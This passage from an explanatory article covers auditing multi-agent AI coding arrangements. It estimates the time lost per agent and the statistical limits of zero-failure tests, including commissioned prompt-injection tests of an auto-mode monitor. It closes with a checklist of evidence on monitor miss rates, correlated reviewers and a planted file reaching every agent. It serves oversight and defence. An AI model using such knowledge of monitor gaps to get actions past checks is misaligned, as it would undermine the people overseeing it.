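| Releaser | 1 | 0.17 | 200 hours | 34 hours |

The releaser makes a tenth of the attempts but accounts for about 96% of the time lost. Halving the coder's miss rate would save less than an hour, while a policy check that stopped nine out of ten bad releases would save about 31 hours.

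This comparison holds only if the coder's mistakes stay in the sandbox. If one in twenty of them ended up in a release, the average time lost because of the coder would rise from 1.5 hours to about 17. The estimate for each agent therefore has to include what other agents may do with its work.

Averages are also a poor basis for decisions about harm an organisation could not recover from. If a leaked signing key would end the business, a low average cost does not justify letting any agent read it.

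### The evidence an auditor should ask for

A test with no failures only sets an upper limit on the failure rate, and the smaller the test, the higher that limit. To show with 95% confidence that a miss rate is below 1%, a team needs to test about 300 different dangerous actions and miss none. Repeats of the same action don't count toward the 300. The prompt-injection tests of auto mode that Anthropic commissioned made 720 attempts across 72 scenarios, and none succeeded. That would put the success rate below about 0.4% if the attempts were independent, but if repeated runs of a scenario tend to give the same result, the tests show only that the rate is probably below about 4%.

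Before accepting an arrangement of agents, an auditor should ask for the following:

| Evidence | Reason to withhold acceptance |
|---|---|
| Each agent's number of checked and unchecked actions in a normal month | Nobody knows which consequential actions skip the check |
| A sample of blocked actions, sorted into dangerous and harmless | The team has no estimate of how often its agents attempt something dangerous |
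| Miss and false-block rates on the organisation's own kinds of task, with the number of different cases and an interval | The only figure is a vendor's average |
| The number of dangerous test cases that both reviewers missed | The team multiplied two separate miss rates as if they were independent |
| A test in which one planted file reaches every agent at once | The team tested each agent only by itself |
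| For each action that is hard to undo, a trial in which every earlier agent has approved it wrongly | Any such action goes through |
| A list of the written rules that no policy check enforces, with the person who covers each | A critical rule exists only in an instruction file |
| The worst damage each agent could cause, including through other agents, and the measured time to stop it | The estimate covers only the agent's own permissions |
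| The name of the person who accepts the remaining risk | Responsibility belongs to a team or a vendor |

This evidence goes out of date quickly. By the time Anthropic published its comparison with Codex, OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review that could change the result. The team should repeat the tests whenever the model, the monitor or the policy changes, and before giving any agent a new permission that is hard to undo.
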